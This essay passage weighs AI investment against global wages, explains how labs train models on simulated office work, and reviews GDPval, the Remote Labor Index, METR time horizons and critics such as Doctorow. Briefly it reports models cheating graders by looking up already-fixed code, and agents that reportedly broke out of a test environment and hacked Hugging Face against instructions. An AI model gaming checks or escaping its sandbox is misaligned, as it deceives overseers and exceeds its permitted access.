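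Market estimates in the trillions can be unreliable. Stanford economist Ryan Cummings called SpaceX's figure "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026), which also cites Uber's 2019 claim of a $5.7 trillion market. That figure covered essentially every journey in 175 countries, including public transport, and Uber built a large business without coming close to it. Amazon's 1997 estimate was too low, describing its market as $90 billion of books. SpaceX itself warns investors that its estimates may prove inaccurate.

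Brunicki thinks professional investors will treat Anthropic's $30 trillion figure as something like a mission statement and build their own forecasts from the company's contracts and products, while small investors may take it literally. If he is right, the figure is a poor guide to future sales, though it shows fairly well that the company wants investors to see it as a business that sells work.

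### How much revenue the spending requires

A rough calculation shows how much of the wage bill the industry would need. Let K be the capital invested, r the yearly return that investors require, and T the number of years before the assets wear out or become outdated. The revenue needed each year is

K × (r + 1/T)

K × r pays investors for the use of their money, and K/T covers the cost of replacing the assets. If K is $3 trillion, r is 10 per cent and T is five years, the revenue needed is 3 × (0.10 + 0.20), or $0.9 trillion a year. That is 1.5 per cent of the world's wages or 5 per cent of American wages.

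The answer depends heavily on T. Chips become outdated much faster than buildings. SpaceX cites an industry estimate that processors and other computing equipment account for about 70 per cent of the capital cost of a data centre. The table shows the result under several assumptions. Its last row adds the trillion dollars that the companies had already spent by July.

| Capital and life of the assets | Revenue needed per year | Share of world wages | Share of US wages |
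|---|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion, 5 years | $0.90 trillion | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| $3 trillion, 15 years | $0.50 trillion | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| $3 trillion, 70% lasting 5 years and 30% lasting 15 | $0.78 trillion | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| $4 trillion, 5 years | $1.20 trillion | 2.0% | 6.7% |

These figures leave out running costs, such as electricity, repairs and researchers' salaries. If running costs took half of all revenue, the revenue needed would double. Other simplifications make the figures too high. The formula applies the 10 per cent to the whole sum every year, even after the companies have recovered part of it, and it treats a 30-year lease as though the tenant had bought the building on the first day.

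The revenue also has to come from outside the industry. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and Fried reports that its payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. That would greatly increase the revenue of SpaceX's AI business, which took in $3.2 billion in all of 2025 and lost twice that amount. But Anthropic has to get the money from its own customers, so the deal only shifts the need for outside revenue from SpaceX to Anthropic.

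### From revenue to jobs

The 1.5 per cent in the table is not the share of the world's workers who would lose their jobs, because an employer will replace a worker with AI only if the AI is cheaper. Each dollar of AI revenue would therefore correspond to more than a dollar of lost wages. If AI cost a third as much as the workers it replaced, the industry could earn $0.9 trillion only by displacing $2.7 trillion in wages. That is 4.5 per cent of the world's wages, or 15 per cent of American wages if all the customers were in the United States.

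AI companies could earn the same revenue by augmenting workers instead of replacing them. If every worker stayed and AI made them all 4.5 per cent more productive, the extra work would be worth about $2.7 trillion at current wages. AI companies that captured a third of that value would again collect $0.9 trillion. Under this formula, investors would do equally well from either outcome.

AI companies can also seek revenue outside payrolls. To earn $0.9 trillion from software budgets alone, they would need about three-fifths of Bajarin's $1.5 trillion, which seems a lot. SpaceX puts the market for consumer AI subscriptions at $760 billion and for digital advertising at $600 billion, again without China or Russia. A fifth of all three markets would bring in about $570 billion, enough to meet the figure in the 15-year row of the table but not those in the other rows. Alphabet and Meta already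 collect much of the world's advertising revenue, so only the additional revenue they earned from AI could count towards repaying the cost of the data centres. Meta clearly hopes for some, since its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that its investment would support the core business as well as new AI projects.

An AI company can earn a lot before its product becomes a major expense for employers, as Anthropic's accounts show. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) pay it $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion that quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a rate of about $67 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The customers Fried describes could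 spend several times as much without having to cut staff to pay for it, though some may cut staff anyway.

Repaying the investment would take revenue large enough to be noticeable beside the world's payrolls, and replacing workers is the most obvious way to earn it. This creates a strong incentive to replace workers, but a mixture of augmentation, software and advertising might also repay the investment. Investors may also lose their money, as people who consider AI a bubble expect.

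### Why companies may not stop at the minimum

Critics like Lovely can accept all of this and reply that no company in a race stops once it has covered its costs. Investors in AI companies have also paid prices that depend on those companies earning much more than the $3 trillion needed to recover their costs. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. For shareholders to earn 10 per cent a year from profits that had levelled off, it would have to make about $175 billion a year. Its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 per cent, which works out at around $7 billion a year. Nolan reports that Anthropic hopes for nearly $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, but with a margin of 40 per cent it would need about $440 billion. That is nearly a third of what businesses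 outside China now spend on enterprise software, and Anthropic is only one of several AI companies.

Investors have less formal power over Anthropic than over most companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its co-founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. If any frontier developer could safely disappoint its shareholders, it would probably be Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic still has about $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised, so it doesn't urgently need cash either.

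Anthropic has less freedom with its suppliers. Fried puts its commitments to buy computing power at $637 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Even the lower figure is more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers pay only for what they use and can leave. This gives it good reason to sell as much as it can to anyone, including employers who want to cut staff.

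Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to competitors if it fails. On that reading, a developer that settled for modest products that help workers would soon lose even its modest profits. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that Anthropic is under pressure to have the most capable model, and such a model could still help people who keep their jobs.

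Competition could also lower prices, and Brunicki expects cheaper open-source systems to reduce Anthropic's market share. Lower prices would be good for customers but would make it harder for the industry to repay its investors without replacing a great many people. If rivals drove the price of AI down to a tenth of the wages it replaced, $0.9 trillion in revenue from replacement would mean $9 trillion in lost wages, or 15 per cent of the world's total. With augmentation, AI companies that kept only a tenth of the gains would have to make workers 15 per cent more productive to earn as much.

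## How AI models are trained and tested on human jobs

Investors could recover their money from AI that replaces workers or AI that helps workers, so a developer's finances don't show which it is building. Lovely's third claim is that the training does show this, because developers train their models on the kinds of work that employers now pay people to do. Lovely describes the training accurately, but what it implies about developers' intentions is less clear, because a good assistant and a good replacement need many of the same skills.

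### From text to office work

A language model is a very large table of numbers, called weights, that turns a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, from books and academic articles to Reddit discussions. The model predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that people would need tens of thousands of years to write that much.

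This stage, known as pretraining, teaches a model a lot about office work, but mostly about its results. A company report contains the final figures but not the clicks, corrections and abandoned drafts behind them. To teach the process, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe roughly how this works, based on interviews with 18 people who build or use the training materials.

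1. Programmers build an environment, which is often a working copy of software that people use in their jobs, such as Excel, Slack or the sales database Salesforce. The model can click, type and run code in it.
2. Someone who knows the work writes tasks for the environment, such as making a table of revenue by region from a raw set of sales data.
3. Each task gets a marking scheme. The marker may be a program that compares the table with a correct one, or a second AI model that follows a written list of criteria.
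4. The model attempts the same task many times, perhaps 64 or 128, and the marker scores every attempt.
5. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the approaches in the high-scoring attempts become more likely.

The last step needs attempts with different scores. If all 64 fail or all 64 succeed, the algorithm can't favour some over others. Several interviewees therefore wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time before training on it. One suggested mixing tasks that the model always fails at first with some that it passes 5 per cent of the time and some 30 per cent. Once it passes a task about 70 per cent of the time, developers might drop it for harder ones. Developers keep collecting tasks that the current model mostly fails, which is the mechanism behind Amodei's remark that gaps in what AI can do close quickly.

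A small industry now supplies these exercises. Deeptune, a start-up that raised $43 million in March 2026, simulates the daily work of accountants and customer support staff in what it calls "training gyms", according to Fortune (2026). Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, built a training environment for legal work with lawyers from top firms, its chief executive says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. OpenAI has bought hundreds of replica websites at about $20,000 each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Barber and Denain heard a figure of around $300,000 for a good copy of Slack, and a usual price of $200 to $2,000 for a single task.

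The cost of computing power helps explain those prices. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Mechanize's founders estimated that a model would soon write 500,000 tokens in a single attempt at a task. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts cost $480, and a developer that reuses the task five times spends $2,400 on it. Saving a few hundred dollars on the person who writes the task would then be a false economy. The founders predicted that AI laboratories would stop relying on cheap contractors and pay full-time experts who spend months on the work.

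Developers began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Office work is now one of the main areas of growth. A founder of one supplier told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". This suggests that they choose jobs because the work is worth a lot and easy to mark, which fits either account of their motives.

### Mechanize's replication training

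In June 2025 Mechanize's founders proposed "replication training", in which a model has to rebuild an existing piece of software from a detailed specification. One of their examples is a tool of about 10,000 lines of code that encrypts and decrypts files. The model's version passes only if it behaves exactly like the original program, so nobody has to judge whether the code is good.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems, or roughly six years of human work at five minutes a problem. Barnett and colleagues calculated that a developer would need exercises amounting to about 10,000 years of work, roughly the effort that went into the video game *GTA V*, to use as much computing power on reinforcement learning as leading developers then used on pretraining. No company could write that many exercises by hand, so it is attractive to train models to copy the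 plentiful finished software on the internet.

The founders acknowledge that engineers rarely have to copy a program exactly and that writing thorough tests takes a lot of effort. They also doubt that replication training will lead to full automation of labour, since a model could become very good at programming from precise specifications and still be poor at management or at planning outside software. Under their proposal, people would still have to decide what the software should do and write the specification, which is already a large part of some programmers' jobs.

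### GDPval, which compares finished work

Developers also test how a trained model compares with the people whose work it has practised. OpenAI's main test of this is GDPval, named after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (2025) selects the highest-earning kinds of knowledge work from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of the American economy. The resulting 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year in total, about a sixth of the American wage bill by Mechanize's figures.

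Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours, and occasionally several weeks. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the model's work equal to or better than the expert's.

When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work that professionals judged at least as good as an expert's on 47.6 per cent of 220 tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months before, scored 13.7 per cent. The best model in a later round scored roughly 74 per cent.

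The score depends partly on the format of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) noted that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 per cent of comparisons on PowerPoint files and only 14 per cent on plain text. The look of the slides may have earned it some of those wins. The instructions were also unusually complete. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that the models had detailed specifications for self-contained tasks, and suggests that the test was therefore a better guide to how well they could assist professionals than to how well they could work without them.

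### The Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects

A month later, the Remote Labor Index produced very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI training data. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers collected 550 past projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept 240, each with the client's brief and the professional's finished work. The projects range from architecture and video to data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half cost $200 or less.

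Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the test launched in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Nearly half the failed projects were of poor quality, which the researchers compared to a child's or an amateur's work, and more than a third were incomplete.

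By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) had first reported it as 16.1 per cent. The score of 15.8 per cent equals 38 acceptable results across all 240 projects, up from six at launch. Better models account for only part of the gain, because the researchers also raised the budget from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it improved.

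Two of the projects show some of what still goes wrong. A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the stone changed to a different cut. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the small prongs that hold the stone looked carelessly made. Another client wanted floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed.

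GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both pass an AI's work if it is at least as good as a professional's. At launch, the best score was 47.6 per cent on GDPval and 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The Windfall Trust attributes the gap largely to the instructions, because the Upwork clients whose projects the Remote Labor Index uses leave out much of the detail that GDPval's tasks include. The Upwork projects also took about four times as long on average and often needed 3D or video software. An employer who wants to replace a worker probably needs both kinds of task done.

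### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can do by the time a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. METR estimates both from the model's results on over a hundred software tasks that human experts have also done.

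METR gives each model the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the time a person needs, a simple version of the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where k sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 50 minutes, roughly the best result when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and that k is 1.

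| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 25 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 50 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 200 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50 per cent horizon of 50 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 12.5 minutes. These figures measure the difficulty of the task, not the time the AI spends on it, which may be much shorter.

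By February 2026 the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

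A model with an h of 40 hours, a working week, would fail half the time on tasks of that length. If k is still 1, it would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. This extrapolates a simple curve a long way, but it shows why an employer might give a model week-long projects and still keep somebody to check them.

Researchers have also found problems with the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore does not represent the same amount of progress. In March, when the tasks were becoming too easy for the newest models, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut those models' estimated horizons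 by up to 20 per cent. Outside software, tasks that take people longer may not be harder for models. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe a piece of music.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

The training procedure depends on a grader that can tell good work from bad, and much office work has no such grader. Some of METR's new tasks tested judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

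One possible remedy is to have another AI do the marking. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted an AI judge until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones. Checking the work properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which today's models do badly both when completing projects and when marking them. A developer that trained a model against such a judge would risk rewarding work that, like GPT-5.5's bathroom, only looks finished.

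Models also learn to cheat when a simple program marks their work. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this was their biggest worry about quality. In one common kind of exercise, the model must fix a bug in an old version of a program, and some models have looked up the later version that already contains the fix. Suppliers revise repeatedly to close such loopholes.

Even when AI-written code passes its tests without cheating, it may not be good enough. METR showed AI-written solutions to real open-source programming problems, all of which had passed the automatic tests, to the maintainers who decide what goes into each project. The maintainers rejected about half, as Lovely recounts in *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*. When METR allowed for this, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from 50 minutes to about eight. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would make up a sevenfold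 gap in about ten months if the gap stayed the same size. There were hints in METR's sparse data that progress on code maintainers would accept might be slower.

The last steps of a job cause similar trouble. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* In February, Brand and Burnham (2026) had warned in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole profession. For instance, the Index leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, though finding out what a client wants is often the hard part.

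### When the worker uses the tool

None of these tests measures what happens when a professional uses the AI. METR measured this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, choosing at random which of their tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer when they could use the tools. The models of the time already did well on programming tests, so this was quite strong evidence that a model can score well without helping a skilled worker on a familiar project.

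The result did not last in a follow-up that METR began that August. METR had trouble finding developers willing to give up AI for half their tasks, and those who returned from the first trial were now nearly 20 per cent more productive with AI. METR thinks the true gain may be much larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were the most likely to drop out, and it is redesigning the study.

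METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the recruitment problem by giving everybody AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and the result was easy to measure because a computer can time a script. It did not test how either group would have done without AI.

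### Whether solo tests steer research towards replacement

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the time horizon all test an AI working alone against a person working alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such tests push research towards replacing people, whatever researchers intend. Developers compete on published scores, and a solo test gives no credit for asking a useful question, admitting doubt or leaving the user better informed, so developers have less reason to work on these skills. The paper cites earlier research in which making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could make the human–AI team worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

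Kulveit and colleagues propose testing teams of people and AI as well as AI alone. Developers would work on real software problems under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how much each group completed, and whether people accepted the AI's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones. They would also test the developers without AI before and after, to see whether their own skills had improved or declined. Because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent test subjects, Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone as a cheap first screen and save the human trials mostly for models close to release.

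OpenAI answers that its test already measures something workers can use. In an interview quoted by BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, said that as models improve, people in the tested occupations can "offload some of their work" and do more valuable things. METR's latest study gives some support to this view. Fable 5 scored nearly four times as high as Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index and was also the better partner for a human researcher. The early-2025 trial is evidence against his view. A model's score when working alone is probably a rough guide to its value to a worker, and a poor guide for experts on projects they know well.

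However, Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that GDPval was also a key way to measure "progress towards our goal of AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at economically valuable work, so a blind comparison with professionals in 44 well-paid occupations comes close to measuring it directly. This confirms that OpenAI is trying to match those workers, but it does not show that OpenAI wants employers to dismiss them.

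The training exercises are somewhat better evidence for Lovely's claim. Barber and Denain report that developers increasingly want suppliers to provide long tasks that a model carries out from beginning to end across several programs. Shorter tasks could be enough to train an assistant for someone who stays in the job. But they also report growing interest in exercises where the model goes back and forth with a user, which a developer interested only in replacement would have less reason to buy.

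The same skill can be used to help workers or to replace them. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to take over "tedious tasks" such as filling in online forms and updating customer records. A sales manager would be glad to hand these over, but a clerk whose whole job is to keep the customer records would have reason to worry. OpenAI's training would have been the same in both cases.

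## Other accounts of what the industry wants

If the same training can produce either a helper or a replacement, developers could have different motives for using it. Many critics are at least as hostile to the AI companies as Lovely is, but do not think the companies are mainly trying to replace labour. Some think developers are selling employers the threat of replacing workers, which the machines can't carry out. Others think developers want power, or hope superintelligence will bring something like salvation. Developers may also just want to make money and be willing to sell whatever customers buy.

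A company can have all of these aims at once. Its central aim is the one it would give up last, so the accounts differ mostly over which aim comes first.

### Selling employers a replacement that doesn't work

Cory Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) makes the best-known case that the threat to replace workers with AI is mainly a sales pitch. Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, calls a person who directs a machine a centaur and a person whom a machine directs a reverse centaur. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he describes being a centaur himself when he wanted to quote a podcast but couldn't remember which one. He had an AI model transcribe thirty hours of audio while he did other work, then searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. His example of a reverse centaur is a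 freelance writer who produced nearly all of a 64-page summer supplement for the publisher Hearst, work that would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. The supplement recommended books that did not exist, and Doctorow thinks the writer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

Doctorow described AI companies' sales pitch in Democracy Now!'s *How to Think About AI*, using an imaginary hospital whose ten radiologists cost $3 million a year in total and each read 100 X-rays a day. An AI company could charge the hospital $1 million for a system that occasionally asks a radiologist to look at a scan again. Patients would get better care, but the hospital's costs would rise to $4 million. According to Doctorow, the AI company would rather tell the hospital to dismiss nine radiologists and share the $2.7 million saving with the company. The tenth would approve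 the machine's reports, answer for its errors, and have 1,000 X-rays to get through each day, or one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift.

The example gives a good reason why a developer might prefer to sell AI that replaces staff. The hospital can pay for it out of the wages it saves, but it would need new money for the better care. In a speech that Willison (2025) quotes, Doctorow said that the boss keeps half of the dismissed worker's salary and the AI company gets the other half. At that rate, the $0.9 trillion a year that the data centres might need to earn would require $1.8 trillion a year in lost wages, or 3 per cent of the world's total.

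Up to this point Doctorow agrees with Lovely about what the industry wants, but he disagrees about what AI can do. In ChinaTechNews' *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), he worried about salesmen persuading bosses to buy AI that can't do a person's job, not about AI that can. He argues that workers who say AI can do their jobs help AI companies raise money and make sales. On this view, Lovely's book presumably does the same, whatever Lovely intended.

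Employers would normally lose customers if they replaced good workers with bad software, but Doctorow argues that a few companies dominate many industries, so customers have nowhere better to go. If he is right, replacement should come fastest where competition is weakest, and a small design studio whose clients can easily leave should be slow to try it.

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related argument. In *The AI Con* (2025), they call AI "a marketing term" for a mixture of products, from software that sorts photographs to systems that decide who gets welfare benefits. Sellers profit when buyers think all of these share one humanlike intelligence. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of the book, they say that AI will not take people's jobs but will make them a lot worse. When Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, one of their fears was that producers would have chatbots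 write scripts and then hire writers to rewrite them at a lower rate.

According to the same summary, text and image generators have drastically cut openings for graphic designers, video game artists and journalists. Employers then rehired some of these workers at a fraction of their old pay to fix the AI's output. Bender and Hanna blame this on software that is just good enough, but designers replaced by bad software have still lost their jobs. They also grant that much of the purpose of AI technology is to remove people from the workplace. Like Doctorow, they disagree with Lovely mainly about what the technology can do.

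Bender and Hanna explain some things better than the replacement thesis does. The thesis treats the worker as the main victim, but a patient or pupil who gets a chatbot in place of a professional also loses. They point out that Greg Corrado, Google's head of health AI, said he would not want the company's medical model to be part of his own family's care. They also explain why employers might cut staff or pay before the software is ready. The technology journalist Merchant (2026) writes in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* that AI has so far mostly made workers miserable and has not replaced tens of millions of them.

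The sales-pitch account doesn't explain well why developers spend so much on making the models work. A company that only needed to impress managers could rely on good demonstrations, without paying for replica websites or exercises built by lawyers. Some of this spending could be marketing, since high scores help sales, but scores have also risen on tests that developers don't control, such as the Remote Labor Index.

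Doctorow rejects the idea that a "word-guessing program" will become superintelligent if developers feed it enough words. This fairly describes pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he gave the example of a language model that plays chess by statistical guesswork and sometimes moves a piece onto a square one of its own pieces already occupies. By then, models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

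But some of the late-2026 evidence supports him. Even the best models failed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects and fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. An employer who dismissed a whole office in November and relied on AI alone would probably have got the poor work Doctorow describes. His account is weakest for software, and it will apply to fewer jobs as the models improve.

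Later figures have weakened his account of the industry's finances. In June 2026 he put the industry's revenue at no more than $50 billion a year and said that it lost more money with every new customer. By the third quarter, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was above that figure, and the company made an adjusted operating profit. Adjusted profits usually leave out some costs, so this profit does not prove that the investment will pay off, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss on every sale.

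The security writer Daniel Miessler accepts the idea of the reverse centaur but sees it as temporary. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, he describes a delivery driver who first drives the car, then mostly supervises it, and finally loses the job to a robot. This is plausible for some jobs, but it assumes that engineers can automate the last small part of the work, which Lovely himself thinks is much harder than the rest.

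Leigh Phillips (2026), writing from the left in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, disagrees with critics who dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that flatters the companies by exaggerating what they have built. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, despite instructions not to use the web. The incident is evidence about danger rather than jobs, but it does show that a company can exaggerate what its product does and still have a very capable product.

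### Power

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the dominance of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Around 2012, researchers found that giving existing algorithms more data and computing power substantially improved models. A few companies already had most of both and hired many of the researchers. Newcomers then depended on these companies for computing power and money. Cloud companies also profit from the data-centre boom even if the AI developers who rent from them fail.

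In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI for years, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they take other people's data, land and water, use poorly paid labour, and justify this with a promise of progress for everyone. Her examples include Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI and Chileans who opposed a Google data centre because of the water it would use.

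These arguments cover much that has little to do with replacing workers. AI Now discusses systems that banks, courts and immigration authorities use to make decisions about people who can't contest them. Such a system can do harm without anyone losing a job, and even if it works badly. Concern with power also helps explain why OpenAI and Microsoft spent years negotiating over who would control the technology. Anthropic's large commitments to buy computing power are good evidence for AI Now's view that newcomers end up depending on the companies that own the infrastructure.

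The power account does much less to explain which tasks models are trained on. If a developer mainly wanted influence over governments and markets, it would be odd to spend so much training models to build spreadsheets, unless selling office work were a way to get that influence. It is also hard to think of conduct that would count against the account, since keeping models secret can be explained as guarding power, and giving them away as trying to make everyone depend on the company.

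*Artificial Power* also said in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon". Anthropic's results have since made that judgement out of date, but the main argument still stands because it never depended on AI being unprofitable. AI would give its owners more power if it did useful work.

Doctorow offers the clearest link between power and replacement. In the Jacobin interview he says that money and expertise are usually in different hands, and that experts have power because they can refuse to work for people with money. A drug company that needs the only pharmacologist who understands a narrow subject has to persuade that person to join. If AI can do the pharmacologist's work, the company can spend more on computing instead. On this view, companies replace experts to take away their power to refuse. In Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*,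 Hanna describes AI as "a cudgel against the working class". The threat of replacement can be effective even if the employer never replaces anyone.

### Hope for superintelligence

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, thinks the industry's leaders hold beliefs that resemble a religion. His *More Everything Forever* (2025) begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has looked forward to immortality and a life beyond "mansions with robotic servants for everyone". Employment is a minor concern for people who believe in such a future. Farrell's review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), compares these hopes to those of the Renaissance alchemists, who persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to spend his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone.

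A hope for superintelligence explains OpenAI's priorities better than the size of the world's wage bill does. The only occupation that Altman and Pachocki single out for automation is AI research, which employs very few people compared with accountancy or customer service. That choice makes much more sense if OpenAI wants AI that can build better AI than if it mainly wants a share of the world's wages. The same hope also helps explain why OpenAI's 2018 charter counts helping others to build AGI as success. A company seeking profit or power would have little reason to make that promise, although OpenAI gave up little by making it, since it was then a non-profit with almost nothing to sell.

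Some critics doubt that the hope is sincere. The journalist Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether talk of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Bender and Hanna similarly think that predictions of doom make developers look powerful and distract from present harms. Some executives may be insincere, but Altman was writing about the dangers of AI years before OpenAI had a product to advertise, and Amodei's warnings have probably made his company less popular with the public.

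Belief in superintelligence can't be the whole explanation, because people who share it act very differently. Yudkowsky now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone. The belief also doesn't explain the conduct of Nvidia or most investors, who can make money without any view about immortality. It is also hard to see why a believer would train models to update sales databases, except to pay for the research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for AI that improves itself, which makes this motive a reasonable guess.

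Farrell's comparison with alchemy fits the promises of eternal life, which are no closer to coming true, but it fits the products less well. Rudolf's alchemists never made any gold, while AI developers already have models that do some paid work as well as a professional.

### Ordinary profit

Doctorow also has a more mundane explanation for the AI boom. According to The New World, a British magazine, he thinks technology companies have needed a new growth story for years and tried cryptocurrency and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) before AI. He told Democracy Now! that a company with 90 per cent of its market, as Google has in search, can't grow much more there. Investors pay less for the shares of a company that has stopped growing. That hurts its executives, who are paid largely in shares, and makes it harder to recruit staff by offering them shares. Such a company needs investors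 to believe in its next product, and it doesn't much matter whether that product replaces workers.

The view that AI companies want profit best fits the companies that seem least interested in replacing labour. Meta renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021 and now spends heavily on AI, including AI for advertising. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who can pay. Profit also explains why Altman could change his message once voters turned against AI, since a company that will sell whatever customers buy has no reason to insist on replacing workers. This account is also consistent with the view that AI is a normal technology, whose effects depend largely on how people choose to use it.

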